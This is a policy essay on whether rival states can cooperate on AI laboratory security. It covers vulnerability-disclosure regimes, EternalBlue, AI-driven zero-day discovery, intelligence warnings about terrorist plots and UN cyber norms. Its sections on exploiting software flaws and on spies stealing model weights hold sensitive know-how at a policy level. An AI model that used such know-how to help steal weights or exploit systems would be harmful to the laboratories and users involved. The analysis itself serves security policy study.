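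A backdoor would be more dangerous in an AI laboratory than it was in Juniper's firewalls. Juniper could protect its customers' later traffic by sending them a corrected version. But if a third country or a criminal group took over an American backdoor in a Chinese laboratory and copied the model weights, the United States would have helped cause the theft it was trying to prevent, and closing the backdoor afterwards would not recover the weights.

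These cases don't justify excluding intelligence agencies from work on encryption standards. Without the knowledge that IBM and the NSA kept secret, DES might have been broken by differential cryptanalysis in 1990. An agency's advice is safer to use when outsiders can examine the reasons for it and reject it. ISO's adoption of Dual EC shows that an international committee alone does not provide that check.

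AES is also an easier case than a laboratory's security. A cipher works the same way everywhere, so NIST could publish it without knowing anything about its users. Useful advice to a laboratory may depend on how its buildings, networks and staff are organised, which a rival would not want to reveal. Even though AES was chosen through an open process, rival states have not depended on it alone. China and Russia have standardised their own ciphers, SM4 and Kuznyechik.

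## Software flaws: disclose them or keep them for spying

Programmers leave plenty of weaknesses in software by accident, so an intelligence agency doesn't have to plant them. When an agency finds a zero-day, it can tell the maker, who will usually fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use it for hacking. Rival states run much of the same software, so a fix protects the agency's targets as well as its own country.

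Governments decide many times a year whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. These decisions are evidence for or against step 4 of the argument against cooperation, the prediction that states will not give up their spies' access for the sake of security.

### How the United States decides

The US government set up its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of it for two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to support its denial, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The process had barely worked until then. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity,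 said that only the NSA had reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and had done so internally.

The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017 for deciding whether to use or disclose software flaws. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that experts had demanded more openness after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools. The review board has members from ten departments and agencies. Defense (which includes the NSA), the CIA and Justice have an obvious interest in hacking, while Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and Energy have more interest in defence. The other members are the State Department, the budget office and the Director of National Intelligence's office. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat.

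A review goes roughly as follows:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to pass it on. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or at once if it learns that criminals or a foreign state are using it.

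Under the charter, the board must consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying or police work and whether the agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers relations with companies and foreign governments. Disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The safety of a Chinese company would count only to the extent that it affected American interests.

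Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist on such an agreement, so other buyers may already have some of the exempted flaws.

The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, 29 of them new and 10 that it had decided in earlier years to keep. This is the only published count, and it comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Officials had previously claimed to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true of the new cases in 2023, the board reviewed about 32 and kept about three. But the government has not published how many flaws it reviewed, kept or exempted, and the intelligence agencies do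 not record how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed.

### Britain gives its defenders the chair

In Britain, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, decides whether to disclose a flaw. GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published their process in 2018. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first and passes difficult cases to a board, usually chaired by an NCSC official. The NCSC's chief executive heads the committee above the board, according to Tech Monitor. Officials whose main job is defence therefore have more formal power than in the United States, although they belong to the same organisation as the hackers.

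GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if doing so has a clear and overriding benefit to national security. It reviews each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who independently oversees the intelligence agencies, also examines the process. The Commissioner began doing so at GCHQ's request and has been legally required to since December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

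SecurityWeek points out that the US and British disclosure processes each exempt flaws the other country has shared, so British officials will not consider disclosing a flaw that came from the NSA.

### China's 48-hour rule

The American and British processes cover flaws that the government has found or acquired itself. Since September 2021, China has also collected flaws that companies find. Its rules (translated in Scott, Bracket and colleagues, *Dragon Tails*, 2022) require firms that provide software or hardware in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers need official approval to publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they may not give an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

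Flaws reported under the rules can reach spies, though the rules do not mention spying. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, found that the ministry passes the reports to China's computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a company that has worked for the military and the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency. In an interview with The Record, Dakota Cary compared this to ordering American companies to report flaws to the government's civilian cyber defence agency and then inviting in the CIA and the NSA.

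The Ministry of State Security also gets flaws through a separate database, which had 151 security companies as partners in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership terms that these companies must submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. The terms require this minimum, but the companies may submit a different number. The figure also can't be compared with the American 39, which counts only the flaws the government disclosed.

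It is harder to establish how much the 2021 rules have helped Chinese hackers. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the following year and called the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso found that one Chinese public database listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems before the rules and ten in 2022, which suggests somebody was holding reports back. Scott and colleagues looked for a wider fall in Chinese researchers' reports to foreign software makers and found a smaller and less consistent effect than they had expected. The rules may also help Chinese defenders, since security companies that see a report early can watch for attacks before a fix is ready.

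Companies have reason to take the reporting duty seriously. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba followed normal good practice by privately telling the maintainers of Log4j, a component of millions of systems, about a severe flaw. A month later the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a contract.

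### EternalBlue: from the NSA to North Korea and Russia

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software. An attacker could take over a computer by sending it specially prepared messages, without the user clicking on anything. A program that used the tool could therefore spread between computers by itself.

Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had kept the flaw secret for more than five years. They described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary and said colleagues had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had taken EternalBlue, the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how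 they got the tool.

On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded about $300 to release them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A British researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

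NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through company networks with the help of EternalBlue. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. Victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. Ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

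Microsoft's fix had been available for two months before WannaCry, so slow updating was also to blame. NotPetya could infect some updated machines as well, because it stole passwords from other machines on the same network. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to install the fix instead of weeks. According to Bailiwick Express, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, told reporters that Britain would "almost certainly" have disclosed a flaw of this kind because attacks using it could spread so easily. He said this after the damage, with the benefit of hindsight.

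A state can also lose a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of other NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

An enemy can learn of a flaw through a leak, as happened with EternalBlue, or find it independently. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it, an assumption known as NOBUS ("nobody but us"). Two studies from 2017 estimated how likely others are to find the same flaw.

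In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-days from a private collection built between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and revealed about 5.7 per cent of those still in the collection. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

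If the yearly chance of rediscovery is *r* and stays constant, the chance that somebody finds a flaw within *n* years is:

*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

The same formula gives the chance that somebody finds at least one of *n* flaws within a year, if the discoveries are independent.

| Yearly rate | One flaw kept for five years | At least one of ten flaws kept for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 per cent | 25 per cent | 44 per cent |
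| 15 per cent | 56 per cent | 80 per cent |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers studied different flaws. RAND's came from skilled hackers who wanted working attacks and had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws reported to software makers. Many of these companies pay for reports of flaws in popular products, which attracts crowds of people who search the same code with similar tools. A state's collection of flaws is probably more like RAND's.

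RAND's figure may still understate the danger from rival states. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, but a Chinese agency that found an American zero-day would keep it secret too. Neither study could measure how much two states' secret collections overlap. The ten flaws that the US government kept and then disclosed in 2023 might have provided some evidence if the government had explained why it decided to disclose them.

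### What Claude Mythos Preview did to the rate of discovery

Both studies describe a time when finding serious flaws took scarce human skill. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

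Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026) describes a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash a machine remotely. Anthropic found it in a search of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Another flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, was 17 years old and gave an attacker complete control of the machine. An agency keeping either flaw secret in 2025 would have had good reason to think no one else would find it.

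Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Of the 1,752 serious ones reviewed by May, most of them by outside security firms, about 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but the outside checks and Mozilla's fixes make them hard to dismiss.

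Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic or a security firm first reproduced each flaw, checked that nobody had already fixed it and wrote a report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic normally waits 90 days before it publishes the details, or about 45 days after a fix appears. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

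Generally available models find flaws too. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. The strongest models have continued to find more. The security company Chainguard claims to have confirmed over a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour Mythos run, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most would let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in.

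### Whether a secret flaw is still worth keeping

Nobody seems to have measured rediscovery again since these models appeared, but the rate has very likely risen. At a hypothetical rate of 40 per cent a year, a flaw would have an 8 per cent chance of staying secret for five years, compared with about 75 per cent on RAND's numbers. Two agencies that search the same code with similar models may also find many of the same flaws.

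Spies have also gained from AI. The NSA is reportedly using Mythos for hacking (Semafor, *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*). An agency that can find a replacement flaw within a week loses little by disclosing one. But it may also see little point in disclosing a flaw that it expects someone else to report soon. By May, maintainers had not yet fixed 455 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and any attacker who found them independently could still have used them.

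AI has probably made any single flaw less valuable to keep without making hacking less valuable. An agency would do better to use a flaw quickly than to save it for years. This could change if defenders learn to fix flaws as fast as models can find them, because old code contains a limited number of serious flaws, though programmers keep adding new ones.

The American review process also looks too slow. Ten agencies with five days to comment could handle the dozens of flaws they disclosed in 2023, but would struggle with the hundreds that a single company reported in the spring of 2026. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) calls for changes to the process because it expects AI to find many more flaws.

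### A flaw in software that both countries' AI laboratories run

Suppose the NSA finds a serious flaw in Linux, the open-source operating system that American and Chinese AI laboratories both run on their servers. The flaw could help American spies steal Chinese model weights, but anyone else who found it could use it against an American laboratory.

Let *V* be the value to the United States of access to the Chinese laboratory, *L* the loss if someone steals the American weights, and *p* the chance that someone else finds the flaw and uses it to steal them. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than *p × L*. If every rediscovery within five years led to a theft, *p* would be 25 per cent at RAND's rate, and *V* would have to be more than a quarter of *L*. At a rediscovery rate of 15 per cent a year, *V* would have to be more than 56 per cent of *L*. The real *p* is lower, because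 a well-defended laboratory doesn't depend on one piece of software. But Linux also runs banks, hospitals and military systems, so *L* should include their losses too.

The United States probably has more to lose than to gain by keeping the flaw secret, since Chinese developers publish many of their weights anyway. It could reasonably disclose the flaw in its own interest, and the fix would also protect the Chinese laboratory. China has less reason to disclose, because its agencies would lose a way into the laboratories with the most valuable models, though Chinese banks and hospitals would benefit from the fix as American ones would.

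The NSA might prefer to warn only American laboratories about a flaw. The VEP allows the board to share a flaw with selected organisations, so American labs' model weights could become safer while Chinese servers stayed open to American spies. But any engineer who learned of the flaw could leak it, and everyone outside the chosen group would remain exposed, so a terrorist group could use the same flaw to steal a Chinese model.

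Warning a Chinese laboratory directly would risk giving the flaw to Chinese intelligence before American laboratories had a fix. Cary and Del Rosso read China's 2021 rules as covering flaws in the products a company uses as well as those it makes. On that reading, the laboratory would have to report the flaw within two days. Telling the people who maintain Linux is safer, because they can prepare a fix and release it to everyone. A Chinese laboratory that found a flaw could also tell them, because the rules let it notify a product's maker abroad but not an American competitor.

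Neither government would have to negotiate, visit the other's laboratories or reveal how it protects its own. But this works only for software that both countries depend on. If the NSA found a flaw in a program that only Chinese laboratories use, disclosing it would not directly protect any American system, and the board would have little reason under its own criteria to do so.

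## Warning an adversary of a terrorist attack

A spy agency can usually warn a rival about a terrorist plot without giving up any of its access, whereas reporting a flaw in Linux gives up one of its ways into foreign computers. The United States has warned both Russia and Iran about attacks by the extremist group Islamic State, at times when it was on very bad terms with both governments and had strong reasons to spy on them.

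### What the duty to warn requires

American intelligence agencies have accepted for decades, at least in principle, that they should warn people whose lives are in danger. In July 2015 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, made this a formal rule, Intelligence Community Directive 191, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). Under the directive, published as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn*, if an agency has "credible and specific" information that somebody is about to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group, it must warn the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The victims need not be American, and the target can be a building, so a warning about a Moscow concert hall can go to the Russian security services.

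An employee who finds such a threat must immediately report it within the agency. One senior officer judges whether the information is credible and specific enough for a useful warning, and another decides whether to waive the duty to warn. An agency may stay silent if the intended victims already know, if they are terrorists or drug traffickers, or if there is no reasonable way to reach them. It may also stay silent if a warning would "unduly endanger" American sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. If no exception applies, the agency should warn when in doubt. Agencies can take disputes with each other to the Director of National Intelligence.

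The exception for sources and methods leaves agencies a lot of discretion, especially when the warning would go to a rival. An agency that does not warn someone must record the reason but does not have to publish it, and no victim can enforce the duty in court. The known cases are therefore mostly ones in which the United States chose to warn, and how often it did not is secret.

### Removing the clues to a source

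A warning reaches a rival as a "tearline", a version of a secret report that keeps the substance but leaves out how the agency learned it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* sets out the rules. Suppose an agency intercepts a call in which one plotter tells another that four gunmen will attack a certain concert hall on Friday. The warning might take shape like this:

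1. The agency writes a secret report that includes the phone numbers, the time of the call and the means of interception.
2. It writes a tearline that mentions only an Islamic State plan to attack the hall on Friday. The tearline has to agree with the secret report, so the agency cannot disguise its source by naming a false target.
3. If another agency suggests different wording, the agency that intercepted the call has to approve it.
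4. An official delivers the warning in person or by another verifiable means. Anonymous delivery is allowed only if nothing else would protect the source or the operation.

The remaining facts can still reveal the source. If only the two men on the call knew about Friday, anyone who reads the tearline can work out that one of them talked or somebody was listening to their phones. The agency could write "in the coming days" instead, which protects the intercept but doesn't tell the police which day to prepare for.

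### The arrests in St Petersburg

On Friday 15 December 2017, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that it had detained seven suspected Islamic State members who were planning a suicide attack the next day. Their targets included St Petersburg's Kazan Cathedral, TASS reported. On Sunday President Putin called President Trump to thank him for a CIA tip. The Kremlin said the information had been "enough to locate and detain the criminals", according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russia Foil Terror Plot, Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017). The White House also said that the American information led to the arrests, in its *Readout of President Donald J. Trump's Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2017).

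Neither government has published the tip, so the only evidence of its importance is their word. But Russia rarely credits a foreign service with a success, which makes the claim more believable. MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017) reports that Putin also promised that Russian agencies would pass on what they learned about threats to the United States. A month later the heads of Russia's three main intelligence services travelled to Washington, and in 2019 Putin thanked Trump for another tip.

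Relations were bad even then. A year earlier, the United States had expelled dozens of Russian diplomats, many of whom it believed to be spies. Douglas London, a retired CIA officer who took part in the 2017 exchange, warns against reading much into its success. He says in RFE/RL's *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking* that daily contact between the services "was never good and it never got better". Even if the tip is poor evidence of a working partnership, it shows that two hostile services can stop an attack without one.

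### Iran denies that a warning came

On 3 January 2024, two explosions killed more than 90 people at a commemoration for General Qassem Soleimani in the Iranian city of Kerman. The United States had killed Soleimani in a drone strike four years earlier. Islamic State said two of its members had blown themselves up.

The United States privately warned Iran more than a week before the Islamic State attack, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack*. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning was early enough, and specific enough about the location, for Iran to have prevented the attack or at least reduced the number of deaths. The official quoted by Bertrand (2024), in *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack*, mentioned only "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders", which would have been almost useless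 by itself, but the official may have been deliberately vague in public. The two countries have no formal diplomatic relations, and it is not known how the warning was sent.

Iran's state news agency quoted a diplomatic source who denied there had been any warning. A security source added that if the Americans had shared something, it was only to protect themselves from Iran's response. A selfish motive doesn't make a warning less accurate, but a government that judges a warning by its motive will probably spend the first hours asking why it was sent, and may never pass it to the police.

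### Crocus City Hall

Two months later the United States warned Russia that Islamic State was planning an attack in Moscow. The Washington Post dates the private warning to 6 March, while the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024) dates it to 7 March and calls it one of many warnings since the previous September. The American embassy also published an alert advising Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for the next 48 hours, according to DW's *Moscow attack*. On 22 March gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of the city, and set it on fire. They killed at least 144 people and injured 551, according to Kozioł's *Russia Shifts Counter Terrorism into War Propaganda* (2024).

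Russian officials complained that the warning had been too general. American officials told the Post that it had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target, and the *New York Times* later confirmed this, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall*. Both accounts could be true, because a warning can name a building without naming the gunmen. Sergei Naryshkin, who heads Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the information had not allowed Russia to "fully identify" the attackers. In St Petersburg the FSB had apparently learned enough to find the suspects. Arresting a cell ends the danger, but police who know only that a concert hall is the target have to guard it every night until somebody decides the threat has passed.

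Russia seems to have acted on the warning at first. One American official said the warning also mentioned a synagogue. The day after receiving it, the FSB announced that it had stopped an attack on a Moscow synagogue, though it may already have known of that plot. A 15-year-old who worked in the Crocus cloakroom said staff had received instructions and security checks had become stricter, with trained dogs. Some American officials guessed that the Russians relaxed when nothing happened within a few days. On the night of the attack, the gunmen met no significant resistance, and Russian media reported that special police took more than an hour to arrive.

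Three days before the attack, Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as "outright blackmail" meant to frighten Russian society. The embassy's alert had appeared about a week before a presidential election in which the Kremlin wanted a high turnout. Mark Galeotti, a British expert on the Russian security services, thinks Putin took it for an attempt to keep voters at home. Russia had other reasons for suspicion, since the United States was giving Ukraine intelligence that helped it target Russian forces. The Conversation's *Why the Kremlin may have ignored any terrorist warnings from the CIA* emphasizes the Kremlin's sense that it was practically at war with the West. But Kozioł notes that Iran had also warned Russia. Iran was hardly trying to help Ukraine, so Moscow had some way to check whether the American warning was invented.

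The United States also told Russia no more than was necessary because it feared exposing its sources or methods, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Antiwar.com. The Kremlin's spokesman cast doubt on this. If the report is right, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the details it withheld would have led the police to the gunmen.

### What Russia left out about Tamerlan Tsarnaev

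Russia has also sent warnings, but one of the best known had too little detail to be much use. In March 2011 the FSB warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living in the United States, and his mother. It described them as religious extremists and said it feared that he would return to Russia to join a militant group. The FBI made a limited inquiry, found no link to terrorism and asked for more information. It got no reply and closed the case in June. That autumn the FSB sent the same information to the CIA, which had both names added to a terrorism database. The FBI asked again for details and again got no answer.

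On 15 April 2013, Tsarnaev and his brother set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Russia shared phone calls it had secretly recorded in 2011 only after the attack, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Caught Bombing Suspect on Wiretap*. In one call, Tsarnaev and his mother vaguely discussed jihad. In another, she spoke to a man in southern Russia whom the FBI was already investigating.

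A review by American inspectors general found that the Russians had not shared all the information they had, according to a US official cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia Withheld Information on Boston Marathon Bombing Suspect, Report Says* (2014). The calls would probably have led the FBI to look harder at Tsarnaev, but they might not have prevented the bombing, since neither contained any sign of a plot in the United States. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Completion of the IC IG Forum Review of the Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014) records that the inspectors general thought the American agencies had generally followed their procedures but identified a few areas where wider information sharing might have been needed.

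It is unclear why Russia withheld the recordings. It may have been protecting its wiretaps, as most intelligence services would. Russia had also long asked the United States for help against Chechens abroad, some of whom the United States did not regard as terrorists. An FBI agent who received another such request without the supporting evidence had little reason to see it as a sign of a threat to Boston.

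### Why warnings leave spies in place

None of these warnings made the recipient noticeably harder to spy on. When the FSB arrests an Islamic State cell, the locks, networks and vetting that protect the Kremlin's secrets do not change. Step 3 of the argument against cooperation therefore fails for this kind of help, because the sender's spies lose no access to the rival. The sender does risk exposing its source inside the terrorist group, but it can decide case by case how much to risk. It has less control over security advice, which protects the recipient against every intruder for years.

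A warning also gives the recipient less. A tip about one cell does not help stop the next one, so a government that relies on tips needs its rival to keep finding plots and choosing to share them. Contact may also be risky. The British government thinks Russian services use meetings with the Americans to find people to target. In 2016 Russia arrested officers of the FSB's cybercrime unit, which had regularly worked with the FBI, and charged them with treason. Leaks to the Russian press suggested that this cooperation was the reason. Their successors were probably reluctant to talk to American officials.

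### A warning about stolen weights

The duty to warn does not clearly cover the theft of a model, because the directive is limited to killing, serious injury and kidnapping. A terrorist might eventually use a stolen model to kill people, but at the time of the theft there would be no impending attack on a particular group. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015) raises the same question about hacking in general, and claims that the NSA has secretly counted threats to property as threats of bodily harm. The directive does not stop an agency from warning of a theft anyway, and the agency might be able to use the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

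To be useful, the warning would need more detail than one about a concert hall. A laboratory already knows that criminals want its weights. It needs to know which account, machine or employee the thieves plan to use, and roughly when. It would also need to know early, since thieves with a fast connection can copy out a model in under an hour. Suppose the United States wants to warn a Chinese laboratory about a criminal gang:

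| Detail in the warning | What the laboratory can do | What China might infer about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| A gang wants Chinese model weights. | Very little that it should not be doing already. | Almost nothing, since anyone could guess this. |
| The gang will try this laboratory next week. | Watch outgoing data and restrict access for a while. | The Americans have a source in the gang or can read its messages. |
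| The gang has bribed a particular engineer. | Suspend the engineer's access. | The Americans have a source in the gang, or they are watching the laboratory's staff. |
| The gang is inside a particular server. | Disconnect the server and search the network. | The Americans are in the gang's computers, or they are in the laboratory's network too. |

The comparison with terrorism fails in the last two rows. A CIA source in an Islamic State cell is no threat to the Kremlin, but an American who can see a thief on a Chinese server may be stealing from it too. Even a warning that reveals nothing about its source could expose American spies, because a laboratory that searches its network for criminals may find them as well. If the criminals got in through a flaw that the spies also use, fixing it will shut out both.

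An agency that learned of the theft by watching the gang could send the warning fairly safely, provided its own people were not also in the laboratory's network. If it learned of the theft from inside the laboratory, it would have to choose between keeping its access and stopping the gang from getting the model. Its choice might depend on whether it had already copied the weights. If it had, it would still have the model the gang was after, but by sending a warning it would lose the next model and its view of the laboratory's plans.

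The agency could try to hide its position by sending the warning anonymously. The laboratory would then have to decide whether to disconnect a valuable server because of a message from a stranger, who might be an intruder hoping to see how the laboratory responds.

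## Cyber rules that protect infrastructure and leave spying alone

When governments negotiate rules for hacking, each wants protection from the others' hackers without having to stop its own. At the United Nations, they agreed not to damage one another's critical infrastructure, but the agreement does not cover spying.

### The eleven norms of 2015

In June 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in computer networks. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists them. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers this round of talks the most influential the UN has held on the subject. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got the infrastructure norms it wanted. The General Assembly then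 called on all UN members to follow the report, and government experts from 25 countries reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

None of the eleven norms mentions espionage. They are voluntary, and the experts added that they do not restrict anything international law already permits. A government that considers spying lawful can therefore accept all eleven and keep spying. The report doesn't explain the omission, but it needed the agreement of governments that ran some of the world's largest spying operations, and they were very unlikely to agree to a ban.

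The norm on critical infrastructure covers an operation only if it breaches the state's obligations under international law, targets critical infrastructure, and intentionally damages that infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. If Chinese spies copied the weights of an American model, the developer would still have the file and its customers would still get answers. The theft therefore wouldn't meet the third condition, even if the developer lost its lead. Deleting the weights, or secretly altering them so that the model gave wrong answers, would probably meet it.

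Each government decides what counts as critical infrastructure. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) gives energy, water, finance and health care as examples and leaves states free to add others. Britain added data centres to its list in 2024. If states also listed AI laboratories, the rules would protect them from sabotage but not from theft that leaves their services running.

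The norm might still cover theft indirectly. A developer that discovers intruders may have to shut down its service for several days to remove them, and its government could argue that the spies had impaired the service. The norm's wording is unclear about whether the impairment has to be intentional.

### What the other norms ask of states

Another norm says that states "should consider how best to cooperate" against terrorists and criminals who use computer networks, by exchanging information, helping each other and prosecuting offenders. This would cover a gang that breaks into an AI laboratory. But a government could arguably comply by considering whether to help and deciding against it.

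The supply-chain norm comes closer to covering spying. Under it, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions", which would seem to rule out a backdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. The 2021 experts suggested that states could also prohibit people from exploiting flaws in ways that compromise the confidentiality of systems. Exploiting a flaw to copy secret weights would fall under such a ban. However, the experts were only suggesting national measures, and governments usually exempt their own intelligence agencies from such laws.

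The norm might also help against non-state thieves. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is a powerful hacking tool, so a government could argue that states should keep it from criminals. Others could reply that a general-purpose model is not a malicious tool.

Under the norm on software flaws, states should encourage responsible reporting and share information about fixes. The norm does not explicitly require intelligence agencies to report flaws they find themselves, so national rules govern those.

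A government that cannot stop an attack launched from its territory may ask another state for help. The 2021 United Nations report also advises the helper not to use the opportunity for malicious activity against that government. By the same principle, American engineers helping to remove a gang from a Chinese laboratory's network should not leave a way in for the NSA. Under this advice, the helper need not withdraw spies who were already there.

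### Whether international law permits spying

States punish foreign spies they catch, but no general treaty forbids states to spy on each other in peacetime. Lawyers disagree about what follows.

Some consider spying lawful because international law lets states do whatever it does not prohibit, a principle usually traced to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. States have also spied on each other throughout modern history without treating their own spying as illegal. But governments usually deny or conceal their spying, which weakens this argument because a state asserting a legal right would normally do so openly.

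Others consider cyber espionage unlawful because it violates sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. On this view, American hackers who enter a server in Beijing from Maryland are acting in China without its consent. The African Union took this position in 2024, declaring that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. But Britain had argued in 2018 that sovereignty does not create a separate rule against hacking.

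A third view is that the law regulates the methods spies use, but not spying itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, takes roughly this approach. Most of the experts thought that an agent who enters another country to plug a device into a computer violates that country's sovereignty, but that copying data from abroad breaks no rule, however serious the loss. A few thought remote theft could become unlawful if the consequences were severe enough, such as the theft of nuclear launch codes.

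A government could compare the weights of a very dangerous model to launch codes. The comparison is imperfect, because stolen launch codes threaten their owner directly, while stolen weights might only help a competitor. It would be stronger if the model could help its holder disable the owner's defences. But only a minority of the experts accepted even launch codes as an exception, so a state whose weights were stolen remotely would have a weak legal case.

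### The UN's new permanent forum

In July 2025 a UN working group open to all member states finished five years of talks. Its final report, *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), reaffirmed the eleven norms. On the law, states agreed that hacking short of force may breach sovereignty "depending on the circumstances", wording that fits more than one of the views above. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* calls the report significantly watered down.

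The report recognised the need to secure AI systems and their training data but did not mention model weights. It also noted that some non-state groups now have hacking abilities once limited to states. States worried about the growing trade in hacking tools but emphasised that such tools could be used lawfully, which leaves room for their own agencies to keep buying them.

One practical result was a worldwide directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. The UN tests it every six months by checking whether the contacts respond. If a gang were attacking a laboratory from another country's territory, the laboratory's government could use the directory to reach the right officials there.

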